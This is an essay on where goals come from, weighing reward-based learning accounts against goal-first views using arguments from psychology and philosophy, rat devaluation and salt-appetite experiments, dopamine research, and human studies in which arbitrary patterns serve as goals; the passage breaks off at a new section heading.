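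An agent learns by making its behaviour more like the behaviour its goal favours. The paper measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a walker now passes the café on 20% of days and wants to pass it on 80%. The divergence is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83

If she changes her habits and passes it on half the days, the divergence falls to about 0.19. She can improve without a separate reward because the goal determines which changes count as improvements.

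The paper proposes telic-controllability to explain how an agent selects a goal. A goal has this property if the agent can get from its usual behaviour to every telic state through a series of sufficiently small changes. At the start of a chess game, checkmate is too remote to guide the next move, but a player can act on the goal of controlling the centre of the board. The paper argues that controllability can stop the regress of higher standards because it is useful whatever the agent wants.

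This explains how an agent might make a goal more workable, but not how it gets its first one. The paper's algorithm takes the agent's current goal as an input and adds intermediate steps wherever part of it is out of reach. Controllability alone would also favour a goal that ranks all experiences equally, since an agent with that goal has no preferred experience to reach. The paper therefore balances ease of control against how finely the goal distinguishes experiences. Two quite different goals could still score equally well on both measures.

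Defenders of reward-first accounts can answer the original argument by saying that the circle has a starting point. In Pope and Turner's example, the baby likes sugar before she has the goal of getting juice. That goal can then give value to a chair that would help her reach the shelf. Each goal depends on values that existed before it. Anyone who accepts innate rewards can give this reply, but someone who holds that all value comes from goals cannot.

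Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives a different reason for linking values to how people represent the world. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, but she still plans lunch by asking herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha's values lie partly in how she divides up her options, not only in the rewards she assigns to them.

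A defender can reply that Masha learned this division from earlier rewards and punishments. Aronowitz accepts that, in principle, an agent could derive its divisions from its explicit values and expectations, but she argues that human divisions also have independent sources, including the geography and architecture of the places where events happen.

### Anticipated feeling in place of goals

In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav explains motivated behaviour without assuming that people select goals first. He uses "affect" for any feeling that varies along dimensions such as good to bad and calm to aroused, including nearly neutral feelings. He proposes that every state a person can represent has some affect, and that people move towards states they expect to feel better and away from those they expect to feel worse.

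Someone with a grant deadline can imagine submitting the application, missing the deadline, reading a new email or eating lunch, and each possibility comes with a feeling. The more immediate and likely a possibility seems, the more it influences her, so missing the deadline may matter more to her than eventually winning the grant. Writing takes her towards the better feelings, and she does not first have to select it as a goal.

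*The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) describes a talk in which Shenhav gave further reasons. Laboratory experiments leave open where goals come from, because the experimenter tells participants what to aim for. If people had one system for emotional value and another for unemotional value, theorists would also have to explain what decides between them. A single scale of anticipated feeling avoids this problem.

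A student in Shenhav's laboratory asked people to list their goals for the coming day and to rate the outcomes of completing and not completing each one. The unpleasantness of not completing a goal was a better predictor of what people pursued than the attraction of completing it. This fits the hypothesis, but the participants already had these goals, so the result cannot show how they acquired them. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* reports that the brain circuits that predicted behaviour also predicted feelings, but this would also be true if feelings accompanied value without causing action.

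At the talk, Rosa Cao asked whether the hypothesis was reinforcement learning under another name. Shenhav agreed that it was not a radical departure for someone committed to a single value function. The difference, in his view, is that standard reinforcement learning requires values for all possible actions in advance, while his agent looks a short way ahead at the few outcomes it currently has in mind. But a model-based learner can also search only a short way ahead, so the difference is smaller than he suggested.

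The hypothesis also does not explain where the feelings come from. Someone who has never applied for a grant must still anticipate how success would feel. If she does this from past rewards, the explanation is close to Byrnes's, but if success appeals to her because she already wants to be a scientist, the explanation starts from a goal. Even if no part of her brain marks the outcome as a goal, she has a goal in the sense used here, because she represents the outcome and acts to bring it about.

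### The case against the passive learner

In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), the psychologist Randall O'Reilly, with Hazy and other colleagues, objects that models of dopamine-based reinforcement learning treat the organism as a purely reactive recipient of rewards and punishments, whose behaviour essentially reflects the sum of past reinforcement. O'Reilly and colleagues argue that people mostly choose actions because they expect them to bring about a state of the world that is currently their goal.

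In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation*, O'Reilly observes that at around the age of two, children start to want particular things so strongly that their tantrums use far more energy than the things could be worth. O'Reilly also describes adults who keep playing a video game when they no longer value the result very much, and the frustration people feel when something blocks a goal and their disappointment when they give it up. The same obstacle would not frustrate someone who did not have the goal, so a theory of motivation has to include the goal itself.

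In O'Reilly's account, a goal combines an outcome, a plan for reaching it and an estimate of whether the outcome is worth what it takes to get it. These parts influence one another until they settle on a combination that fits, and the brain keeps that combination active while the person pursues the goal. He and his colleagues built a simulated rat called Emery, which looks for meat, water, sugar and vegetables in a plus-shaped maze. On each run, Emery has two bodily needs and must also consider possible drawbacks, such as rotten meat. The simulation shows that the parts can work together to select a target, but because the programmers built in the bodily needs, it does not show that goals can form without them.

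Defenders of reward-first accounts can accept most of this. O'Reilly says that biological needs ultimately drive goals, and suggests that the brain may have innate motivational states that keep people engaged with their goals. If progress towards a goal is innately pleasant, it is a primary reward. Describing reinforcement learners as "passive" also overlooks model-based learners, which already choose actions for their predicted outcomes. O'Reilly's examples are stronger evidence against the idea that such a learner reconsiders everything at each step, since people often persist after the outcome has lost much of its appeal.

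Experiments on curiosity offer some support for O'Reilly. *Curiosity and the desire for agency* found that people who were curious about an answer waited longer before revealing it and asked for more hints. If they had only wanted the answer, they should have revealed it sooner, so the paper concludes that they wanted to find it themselves. A defender of the reward account can reply that finding the answer oneself is another intrinsic reward, and point to evidence in the same paper that infants as young as four months enjoyed a small reward of information only when their own actions produced it. The infants' age makes an innate reward more plausible, but it does not prove that the adults in the experiments were seeking the same thing.

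### Reflection on what is worth doing

Another argument is that reflection is a source of goals separate from reward. Some thoughts that lead to action, such as hunger and thirst, persist throughout life and change little with experience. Others, such as judgements about what is worthwhile, can change through reflection. A believer may stop praying after deciding that the idea of a god is inconsistent with everything else he knows. A philosopher may revise her view of ethics and then live differently. Nobody has to reward either of them first.

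The best reply is again Byrnes's idea that the brain scores every thought, including thoughts during reflection. If teachers once corrected the former believer for contradicting himself, he may now find contradictions unpleasant, and when he notices one, the value his brain assigns to praying can fall.

This reply shows that reflection and reward are compatible, but not that reward explains which conclusion he reaches. Two people who dislike contradictions equally may reach different conclusions because they have different evidence or because one reasons better. An explanation of their goals therefore has to include their reasoning as well as their rewards. But the argument does not show that reasoning could motivate someone who had never found anything good or bad. People may first learn what is good for them through pleasure and pain, then extend the idea to others through empathy and reflection.

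### Goals copied from other people

Some goals seem to come from other people. A student nearing the end of school may start comparing universities because everyone around her does. She has never been to university, and any benefits of her choice will come years later, so she cannot have learned to plan for it by trial and error. On this view, people pick up goals and ways of planning from those around them, and the ones that brought success spread more widely over the generations, so children now inherit ready-made roles such as the entrepreneur.

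A defender of the reward view can ask why the student copies these people and not others. One likely answer is that their approval rewards her. If approval is a primary reward, or predicts one, she learns to want what they praise. Supporters of the copying view can accept that approval explains why she adopts the goal of going to university, and still insist that she got the idea from other people and would not have got it from reward alone.

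People can also copy a behaviour without copying the goal behind it. As with Byrnes's cake order, the student may have copied only a routine, filling in application forms just because her friends are.

### Intentions and momentary choices

People often pursue a goal for days or years. The philosopher Chandra Sripada holds that such projects consist of a series of immediate decisions. Michael Bratman, another philosopher, argues that people also form intentions about the distant future, and that these intentions then control what they do. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a 2026 conference abstract, supports Bratman's view.

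Its central case is a burdensome task that someone must do before Friday but can postpone on each day from Monday to Thursday. Delay increases the risk that something will prevent them from doing it. Suppose doing the task on Monday has a value of −5, each day of delay adds an expected loss of 1, and the person gives anything after today half its weight. On Sunday, doing the task on Monday counts as −2.5 and on Tuesday as −3, so they prefer Monday. On Monday morning, doing it that day counts as −5 and doing it on Tuesday still counts as −3, so they put it off. The same thing happens on Tuesday and Wednesday.

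An intention can prevent this if the person does not keep reconsidering it. The abstract argues that people need a form of memory that retains the intended action and protects it from temptation. In the reinforcement-learning models it discusses, memory only gives the agent information about the world and possible rewards.

The abstract lists three explanations that such models could offer and describes all of them as unsatisfactory. The first is that doing the task early shows it was not really worse than the alternatives, which makes resisting temptation impossible by definition. The second is that the agent calculates the growing risk of delay and adopts a policy of acting early. The third is that the agent imagines the early action in advance and learns to treat the sequence leading to it as a single unit.

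In some cases, the explanation based on risk is stronger than the abstract suggests. If the person instead reduces the weight of a cost by 10% per day of delay, then on Monday morning doing the task that day counts as −5 and doing it on Tuesday counts as −5.4, so they do it at once without any special intention. The argument therefore depends on cases in which preferences change as the time to act approaches.

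Reward might also teach people to keep their intentions. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and Jill O'Reilly list three advantages of sticking to a chosen goal: it saves mental resources, protects the goal from interference and supports motivation when no immediate reward is available. A learner that kept its plans could get more reward over time than one that constantly reconsidered them. Training might then strengthen the tendency to keep plans, though the learner would still need some way to store a commitment.

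### Which claims the arguments affect

None of these arguments refutes the weak claim that a learner without any reward signal forms no new goals. Circularity would be a serious problem for this claim only if there were no innate rewards. Reflection and curiosity come closest to being counterexamples because neither involves a visible outside reward, though either may involve an internal one.

The arguments count more against the strong claim that reward is enough for a general learner. They suggest that the learner also needs a way to divide up its options, the ability to reason about abstract ideas and a way to keep a goal active. A defender of the claim could say that training on reward would produce all three, but would then have to show a case where it did.

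The middle claim adds a learned model of the world to reward, which answers part of the challenge. A model that includes other people could predict which goals they would approve of, so copying need not be a separate ingredient. The argument from intentions is harder to answer, because an agent can have an accurate model of the week and still postpone the task every morning. But the person in that example wanted to finish the task from the start. The intention helps them keep that goal, while the middle claim is about how they came to have it.

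## Animal experiments on rewarded action and its goals

Experimenters have used outcome devaluation and contingency degradation to find out when a rat presses a lever to get food and when it presses out of habit.

### A devaluation experiment

In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, Alcaraz, Fresno and colleagues (2018) trained rats to press a lever and to push a tilting device. One action earned grain pellets and the other earned sucrose pellets. At first, a fixed number of responses produced a pellet. Later the number varied randomly, averaging ten.

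Each rat then ate freely from one of the two foods. In the first experiment, the control rats ate an average of 10.8 g. Immediately afterwards, the experimenters gave each rat access to both the lever and the tilting device, neither of which now produced food.

The design uses two foods because a full rat might do less of everything. General fullness should reduce both actions, whereas losing interest in grain should reduce only the action that earned grain. The control rats favoured the action that had earned the food they had not just eaten. There were only seven, and a difference this large would occur about 3% of the time if it made no difference which food they had eaten. In a second experiment, with eight control rats, the figure was 0.2%. When the experimenters then offered both foods, the rats ate less of the one they had filled up on than of the other, which confirmed that the meal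 had lowered the value of that food in particular.

Another way to devalue a food is to pair it with illness. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual procedure. A rat eats the pellets away from the lever and receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick. A comparison group gets the pellets and the injections on separate days, so these rats get just as sick but don't associate the illness with the food. If the first group later presses less than the comparison group in a test without pellets, the rats must have learned that pressing produces the pellet they now dislike.

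Alcaraz and colleagues then tested the same rats with contingency degradation. After retraining the rats, they weakened the link between one action and its food. The control rats performed that action less, and still favoured the other in a final test without food. These rats had therefore met both the desire and belief criteria for goal-directed action.

Some of the other rats received a drug that inhibited neurons running from the frontal cortex to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. These rats still preferred to eat the food they had not filled up on, but they worked equally for both foods. However, they could tell which action had become less useful. When the drug instead inhibited neurons running from the thalamus to the cortex, the rats failed the final contingency test and had a milder problem with devaluation. Knowing what an action causes and using the present worth of its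 outcome therefore depend on partly different connections. All the rats had earned food in the same way, so their history of reward was not enough to make their actions goal-directed. The drug was active during both training and testing, so the experiment does not show whether the rats failed to learn or failed to use what they had learned.

A sceptic could also object that the control rats may have just found the grain lever less attractive after eating grain, without knowing what pressing it does. Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016), in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, built a computer model in which the sight of a lever activates a representation of its food and the food's current value. Their simulated rats reproduced the results of several devaluation experiments. An experimenter could rule out the sceptic's explanation with a single rod that earns grain when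 a rat pushes it left and sucrose when the rat pushes it right, because the same rod would remind the rat of both foods.

### Training that turns an action into a habit

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with the finding that long training can turn an action into a habit. In later experiments, the amount of training mattered less than that finding suggests.

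Bouton's laboratory obtained habits after about 360 rewarded presses when the lever was available throughout long sessions. In another procedure, rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, these rats still pressed less once the pellets had been paired with illness. Pellets became available at random intervals averaging 30 seconds, so about half of the tones ended without one. When every tone brought a pellet, habits developed, even though the rats made the same number of rewarded presses as a comparison group that got pellets in half of the tones.

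| How rats earned pellets | Pressing after the pellets became unpleasant |
|---|---|
| Lever available throughout long sessions, about 360 rewarded presses | Did not fall |
| 30-second tones, half with a pellet, about 1,054 rewarded presses | Fell |
| 30-second tones, all with a pellet | Did not fall |
| 8-minute tones, all with pellets, extended training | Did not fall |

Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing when the reward for it is fully predictable. Rats that earn pellets only during tones can develop habits even though they experience a clear connection between how much they press and how much they earn. This counts against an older explanation, that habits form when pressing faster stops bringing more food. Bouton's explanation also has an exception, because when the signal to start was the lever sliding into the box, habits formed whether or not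 every insertion led to a pellet.

Other laboratories have obtained mixed results. In the first experiment of *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, extensively trained rats remained sensitive to devaluation when food became available about every 90 seconds, but not when it became available about every 15 seconds. The rats on the 15-second schedule also received more food in total, so this experiment alone cannot separate the effect of how often food became available from the effect of how much they received. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* found that rats still worked less for alcohol after drinking their fill, even after at least 100 training sessions, although individuals varied. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, which compared rats after 2, 8 and 16 sessions, insensitivity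 to devaluation appeared at the start of learning. Work with people has been no more consistent. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally, and *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that some apparent habits come from devaluation procedures that did not work properly.

These results complicate the idea that animals acquire goals because some activities reliably bring reward. In Bouton's experiments with tones, the most reliable reward produced habits, while uncertain reward kept the action goal-directed. But unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings could undo these habits and make the rats sensitive to the outcome again, so the rats still knew what pressing produced.

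### How a food becomes worth working for

The psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson asked how an animal knows what an outcome is worth. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food new to them, either high-protein pellets or a sugary solution. He then deprived some of the rats of food and tested them all without giving any reward. The hungry rats pressed more than the others only if they had previously eaten the new food while hungry.

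The rats apparently had to discover that the food was better when they were hungry, a process called incentive learning. Suppose a rat expects ten presses to produce one pellet, but has only eaten pellets when it was full and each was worth 1 to it. Hunger has raised a pellet's worth to 3, but the rat's stored estimate is still 1, so it has no additional reason to press. After it eats a pellet while hungry, the estimate rises and pressing becomes more attractive, even though its belief about what the lever does has not changed.

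Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, adapted this method to mice. The mice had to press a left lever several times to gain access to a right lever, which delivered sucrose solution when pressed once. The mice trained after only two hours without food. By the last day of training, those that had learned the task pressed the left lever an average of 46 times per session, at a rate of 0.58 presses per minute.

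The experimenters then left 11 of the mice without food for 16 hours and gave them sucrose without requiring them to press. The next day, still on this longer restriction, these mice could press the left lever for five minutes without reward. They pressed more than they had in training, while the five mice that had stayed on the two-hour schedule pressed about as much as before. The difference between these small groups was of borderline statistical significance.

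A further experiment isolated the effect of tasting the sucrose. All the mice went without food for 16 hours, but only some received sucrose before the test. Those that had tasted it while hungry pressed more, and it made little difference whether they had tasted it in the training box or elsewhere. Neither hunger nor time in the box was enough to increase pressing without the sucrose.

Baltz and colleagues also reduced activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, while mice tasted the sucrose in the new state. Their licking showed that they still responded to the change in how good the sucrose tasted, but they did not adjust their later pressing. An animal can therefore react to a food's new value without using it to decide what to work for. Mannella and colleagues review similar findings for the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. When experimenters inactivated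 one part of it while rats were filling up on a food, the rats later worked for that food as if it had kept its value. Inactivating the same part after the rats had eaten did not have this effect.

Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, list thirst, warmth, sexual reward, drugs and illness as cases with the same need for direct experience. In one experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for liquid sucrose, or the reverse. When the experimenters made the rats thirsty instead, the rats worked harder for the sucrose only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Similarly, rats trained while hungry did not immediately press less when they were no longer hungry.

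This is the closest direct evidence that outcomes become goals through experienced reward. It links eating the food in a certain state to how hard the animal later works for that food when none is available. It also suggests that changes in pressing don't merely reflect how attractive the lever is. Burton and Balleine point out that responses to cues for food often change directly with an animal's needs, so if pressing depended only on the lever's attraction, it should have changed before the animal tasted the food in that state.

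But the food was already rewarding when these animals learned to press for it, so the experiments show how a goal gains or loses value rather than how an animal acquires its first goal. A study of young rats, cited by Burton and Balleine, comes a little closer to showing how first goals are acquired. Hungry pups did not look for food unless they had previously eaten it while hungry, and thirsty pups similarly had to learn to look for water. The need was present from the start, but the pups had to learn what would satisfy it. This supports the weak claim, that reward is necessary, more clearly than the strong claim, because an animal must also know which action produces the food.

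### Learning a maze without food

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik's 1930 experiment suggests that animals can acquire this other kind of knowledge before they have much use for it. At the time, many psychologists believed that reward worked by connecting a situation to a response. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts how Tolman mocked this idea by describing a rat that responds "helplessly" to stimuli that call out its walkings, runnings and turnings.

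*Tell me why* summarises an experiment that compared three groups of hungry rats in a maze. The first group found food at the end of the maze from the first day and steadily improved. The second never found food and improved little. The third found no food until the eleventh day, but then soon caught up with the group that had always received food, and even became faster. These rats had evidently been learning the maze during the ten days without food, although their behaviour had hardly shown it. This is called latent learning.

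The experiment gives some support to the middle claim, that reward is enough when a learner also has a model of the world. The rats used knowledge of the maze that food had not taught them, and the food gave them a reason to use it. A defender of the strong claim has to explain how they acquired that knowledge. One possible answer is that the maze offered some reward even without food. *Tell me why* points out that leaving the maze was a small reward, which would also explain why rats that never found food improved slightly. Exploration may have been rewarding too.

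The rats' behaviour during the unrewarded period also matters. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes a later experiment in which some rats could explore a maze while others were confined and could not. The type of exposure significantly affected how they later learned to find food. Rats may therefore need to move about to build a useful model, and something has to make them do so.

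The weak claim still stands either way, because a rat can know where a passage leads without wanting to get there, and the rats ran quickly only after they had found food.

### Salt that was always unpleasant

A more serious difficulty comes from an experiment in which animals were attracted to something they had never enjoyed. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) squirted water three times as salty as seawater into rats' mouths through a tube, and the rats reacted with disgust. Before each squirt, a metal lever slid into the cage and a sound played. A different lever and sound came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing.

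The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any squirts.

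The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any previous day, although pressing had never produced salt. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the third lever. They did not taste the salty water in their new state until later that day, and they then reacted to it as pleasant.

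A purely model-free learner could not have done this, because its stored value for the lever would still have been negative. The rats must have remembered that the lever signalled salt and combined this memory with their current bodily need for it.

After the rats' salt levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the extremely salty solution again. They had been free to drink a weaker salt solution in the meantime, so they may have learned something about salt as their need for it declined. Such learning cannot explain their first approach to the lever.

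Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, describe the problem that the result poses for planning. A planner might predict that the lever will lead to salt, but its only memories of intense salt are bad, so its experience could not supply the new positive value. Byrnes's account, in which innate circuits respond to learned predictions of sensations, offers a possible solution. Seeing the lever could activate a prediction of saltiness, and the circuits could treat saltiness as good whenever the body lacks salt. The reward would then depend on an innate rule, and the rat would not need to have experienced intense salt as good.

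The salt experiment's result may differ from Balleine's because approaching a cue can be an automatic reaction to what the cue predicts, whereas pressing a lever for food depends on what the animal expects the pressing to achieve. Dayan and Berridge suggest that this second kind of behaviour may rely on remembered experience of the outcome, which would explain why rats often have to taste a food again. The salt experiment therefore shows that a cue can become attractive without past reward, but not that the rats had the goal of obtaining salt, since nothing they did to the lever could produce it.

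Dayan and Berridge also cite older experiments in which rats with a new need for salt returned to places associated with it, or worked for things associated with it. If these rats chose an action because it would produce salt, then an outcome can sometimes become a goal before the animal has tasted it in the new state. But a cue for salt might instead have drawn them to the right place and made them more active there. An experiment could separate these explanations by training rats to push one rod in two directions, with salt following only one of them, then creating the need for salt and recording which way they push before they taste it again.

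### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Researchers have looked for a physical counterpart of the prediction error in neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. On the standard view, a burst of dopamine signals that things have gone better than expected and strengthens whatever the animal has just learned or done. The idea grew out of experiments on conditioning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* mentions one result that fits it well, second-order conditioning. If an animal has learned to respond to a cue that predicts food, and a new cue then comes before the old one, the animal can learn to respond to the new cue too. Value has spread backwards from the old cue to the new one, as it did from C to A in the earlier example.

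Researchers can test whether such signals cause behaviour by stimulating the brain. *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* (Koszeghy and Passecker, 2026) reviews experiments on the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons. Stimulating it with electricity, drugs or light makes cues more attractive, and people and animals will repeat an action that delivers the stimulation. So a signal inside the brain can make them prefer an action even when the action brings no food, water or other ordinary reward.

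Such an experiment does not establish whether the signal normally teaches the animal that the action is valuable or makes the animal want whatever is in front of it, which researchers distinguish from liking it. Dayan and Berridge report that stimulating dopamine or opioid systems after training can make a familiar cue more attractive the next time the animal meets it. Since the stimulation came after the cue and reward had been paired, teaching cannot be its only effect.

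In another interpretation, Koszeghy and Passecker propose that the ventral striatum selects a goal and keeps an animal engaged with it. They cite two patients who received electrical stimulation there for depression. Within about a minute, one said that he was in Cologne, had never seen its cathedral and planned to visit it. He went the day after the operation. The other said she wanted to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime from 12 years before. Two remarks are weak evidence, because patients may think of such plans without stimulation. But if the stimulation did prompt them, it seems to have activated ideas the patients already had, rather than gradually building new goals by rewarding actions.

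Recordings show that the dopamine response to a taste also depends on the state of the body. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that when rats tasted salt under normal conditions, their dopamine neurons became less active than usual. After the rats had lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks than sucrose did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reproduced such responses with a homeostatic learner of the kind Juechems and Summerfield describe. But a signal that varies with bodily need could either teach an animal or motivate it at that moment.

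### Punishment and what animals learn from it

According to Burton and Balleine, the systems that respond to good and bad events inhibit each other. Rats will learn to escape from a cue that signals that expected food will not come. The absence of food can also substitute for a shock in experiments on blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue because a familiar one already predicts what is coming. A cue for missing food reduces what a rat learns about a new cue for shock, and a cue for missing shock reduces what it learns about a new cue for food. This supports the arithmetic of the earlier avoidance example, in which escaping an expected shock produced a positive error.

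A rat that avoids shock doesn't necessarily have safety as its goal. When a rat keeps running to a safe room after the experimenter has disconnected the shock, it may still expect a shock if it stays where it is. It may also be acting out of habit, or reacting automatically to a frightening place.

The rats that retreated from the salt lever achieved nothing by it, because the salty water arrived through a tube wherever they stood. Dayan and Berridge think the rats would probably have kept retreating even if doing so had made the salt more likely, and cite earlier experiments on such self-defeating reactions. By the belief criterion, this behaviour is not goal-directed.

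Experiments with illness provide better evidence that animals can represent a bad outcome. A rat that stops pressing a lever for a pellet after the pellet has made it sick is using knowledge of what the lever produces. Direct experience seems to matter here too. Burton and Balleine report that the rat presses less only after it has come into contact with the food again following the illness, as though it had to discover that the food was now disgusting. Repeatedly pairing the pellet with illness gives the rat a chance to make that contact.

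A comparable test of avoidance would change how bad the punishment is. Suppose rats learned to press a lever to prevent a squirt of very salty water, and the experimenter then made them severely deficient in salt. A rat that pressed to prevent the taste should stop, though perhaps only after tasting salt in its new state. A rat that pressed out of habit would continue, and so miss the salt it now needed.

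### From the laboratory to the wild

Most of these experiments depend on deprivation. Baltz and colleagues found that 7 of 22 mice deprived of food for two hours failed to learn to press for sucrose, compared with 1 of 17 deprived for 16 hours. Deprivation makes behaviour easier to study, but it also makes one outcome unusually important to the animal. A wild animal may have to choose between eating, resting, finding a mate and watching for predators, and experiments with one or two foods reveal little about how it does so.

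Laboratory surroundings are also simpler than most natural ones. A wild animal rarely finds food in the same place, in the same way, every time it looks. If Bouton is right that uncertain reward helps keep actions goal-directed, laboratory procedures with predictable reward may exaggerate how easily animals form habits. But wild animals also follow familiar routes, which may encourage habits that a short experiment would miss.

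Laboratory animals also have unusual histories. Robinson and Berridge chose salt shortage because most laboratory rats have never experienced it, whereas wild animals often do. A wild rat may already have learned the value of salt when its body needs it, so it would be harder to tell whether its response was innate or learned.

The largest gap is that these experiments don't show where new kinds of goals come from. The experimenters chose outcomes that rats were already prepared to value, such as sugar, salt and water, and supplied the lever that produced them. This let them measure how experience changed the value of those outcomes, but it didn't show how an animal discovers for itself which things around it are worth pursuing, as it must in the wild.

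## Human experiments on goals that create their own rewards

Unlike the rats, people can work for something that meant nothing to them a minute earlier, because someone has told them it counts as success. If they then learn from reaching that goal much as rats learn from food, goals also influence what is rewarding.

### Learning from meaningless patterns

Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, asked students to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures, such as vegetables or cartoon characters. In half the blocks, a correct key produced the message "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the other half, students saw one of two abstract patterns instead. Before each choice, the screen showed both patterns, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". The pattern shown as feedback had no label, so students had to remember which one meant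 success.

In the first experiment, the patterns changed on every trial, so no pattern could have gained value from earlier successes. The second experiment used the same two patterns throughout. The students took part online for course credit. Molinaro and Collins excluded those who missed many trials or responded carelessly, which left 90 of 125 students in the first experiment and 93 of 121 in the second.

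| Experiment | Correct with points | Correct with patterns |
|---|---|---|
| New patterns on every trial | 79% | 65% |
| Same two patterns throughout | 79% | 76% |

Guessing would give 33%, so students learned well even from patterns they had never seen before. People can therefore learn from an outcome that doesn't have its own history of reward.

It is less clear whether the patterns worked as rewards. A student who presses K and sees the goal pattern can remember that K is right for the carrot without finding the pattern rewarding. This is easy because the feedback was always accurate. An earlier brain-imaging experiment by McDougle, Collins and colleagues (2022) offers some evidence against this explanation. According to Molinaro and Collins, regions that receive or release dopamine responded similarly to points and to goal images. The signals were also more reliable when the prefrontal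 cortex had been more active while people took in the goal. But in one part of the striatum, the prediction-error signal for goal images was not statistically significant.

The comparison with "ordinary" reward is also limited. Points in this experiment could not be exchanged for anything, and the students received their credit for taking part. Molinaro and Collins therefore compared a new symbol of success with a familiar one, and neither was a primary reward.

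### Why the patterns taught less

Students might have learned less from patterns than from points because they sometimes forgot which pattern was the goal. To check, Molinaro and Collins had them press a separate key to "collect" each point or goal pattern. Students rarely made mistakes. In the first experiment they made more with patterns than with points, but students with a larger difference in mistakes did not show a larger gap in learning. In the second experiment, students recognised patterns as accurately as points and still learned slightly less from them.

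Remembering a new goal on every trial also takes up working memory, which students needed for the keys. Keeping the patterns the same reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to 3, so memory probably mattered a good deal. But seeing the same pattern repeatedly may also have made it more attractive.

A third possibility is that reaching an arbitrary goal is less rewarding. Molinaro and Collins fitted a learning model in which a point was worth 1 and a goal pattern could be worth more or less. They estimated that a goal pattern was worth 0.71 on average in the first experiment and 0.94 in the second, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out 1. If the model corrects a key's value by half the prediction error, a first success raises the right key's value from 0 to 0.5 after a point, but only to about 0.36 after a pattern worth 0.71. Students with lower estimates had larger gaps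 in learning, but this is weak evidence because both measures come from the same key presses. The students' ratings are more independent evidence. In the second experiment, they rated getting a goal pattern at 3.41 and getting a point at 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants also came to like the goal pattern more than the other one. They had no preference before the instructions, but by the end they rated the goal pattern 0.65 points higher on a five-point scale. A violinist whose teacher tells her to aim for a clean scale might come to like clean scales in the same way. But the experiment did not test whether participants would still work for the pattern after it stopped counting as success.

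A defender of the reward-first account could argue that the students already wanted to do well, perhaps after years of praise and good marks, and that the instructions only told them what doing well looked like. On this account, the pattern gets its value from an older goal, just as a chair becomes valuable to a baby who wants to reach the juice on a shelf. The experiment cannot rule out this explanation.

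### Choosing goals by their value

If reaching goals is rewarding, the rewards may affect which goals people choose. Molinaro and Collins (2023) argue in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* that people choose goals much as they choose actions, by comparing learned values. Someone may value the goal of becoming a doctor because they can predict the salary and what it would buy, or because they have watched a parent do the job. People also tend to return to tasks at which they have succeeded.

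Suppose a girl chooses each afternoon between the violin and chess, and both start with a value of 0.5. She counts a well-played piece or a won game as a reward of 1, and each outcome moves the value of the activity she chose halfway toward the reward she got. If she chooses the violin and plays well, its value rises to 0.75 while chess stays at 0.5, so she is more likely to choose the violin tomorrow. If she plays badly, the reward is 0 and the violin's value falls to 0.25, so she is more likely to choose chess. Early luck could therefore influence a lasting interest. Molinaro and Collins suggest that such a loop may help explain how interests develop and how drug use can lead to the persistent pursuit of drugs.

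They acknowledge that this makes their theory circular, but also link the value of some goals to innate bodily needs, which could give the circle a starting point. In the example, the girl begins with two candidate goals and a standard of success for each, and the loop does not explain where she got them.

An agent that rewarded itself for reaching its own goals would also get the most reward by choosing very easy ones. The girl could play a single note and count it as a success. But when people are given tasks of different difficulty, they tend to choose ones that are neither trivial nor impossible, and they move on to harder ones as they improve. Molinaro and Collins explain this by learning progress, meaning recent improvement at reaching a goal. Defenders of the weak claim could treat progress as an intrinsic reward. Unlike many such proposals, this one can be tested, because a researcher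 can calculate progress from someone's past scores before they choose their next task.

### Avoiding a punishment that no longer counts

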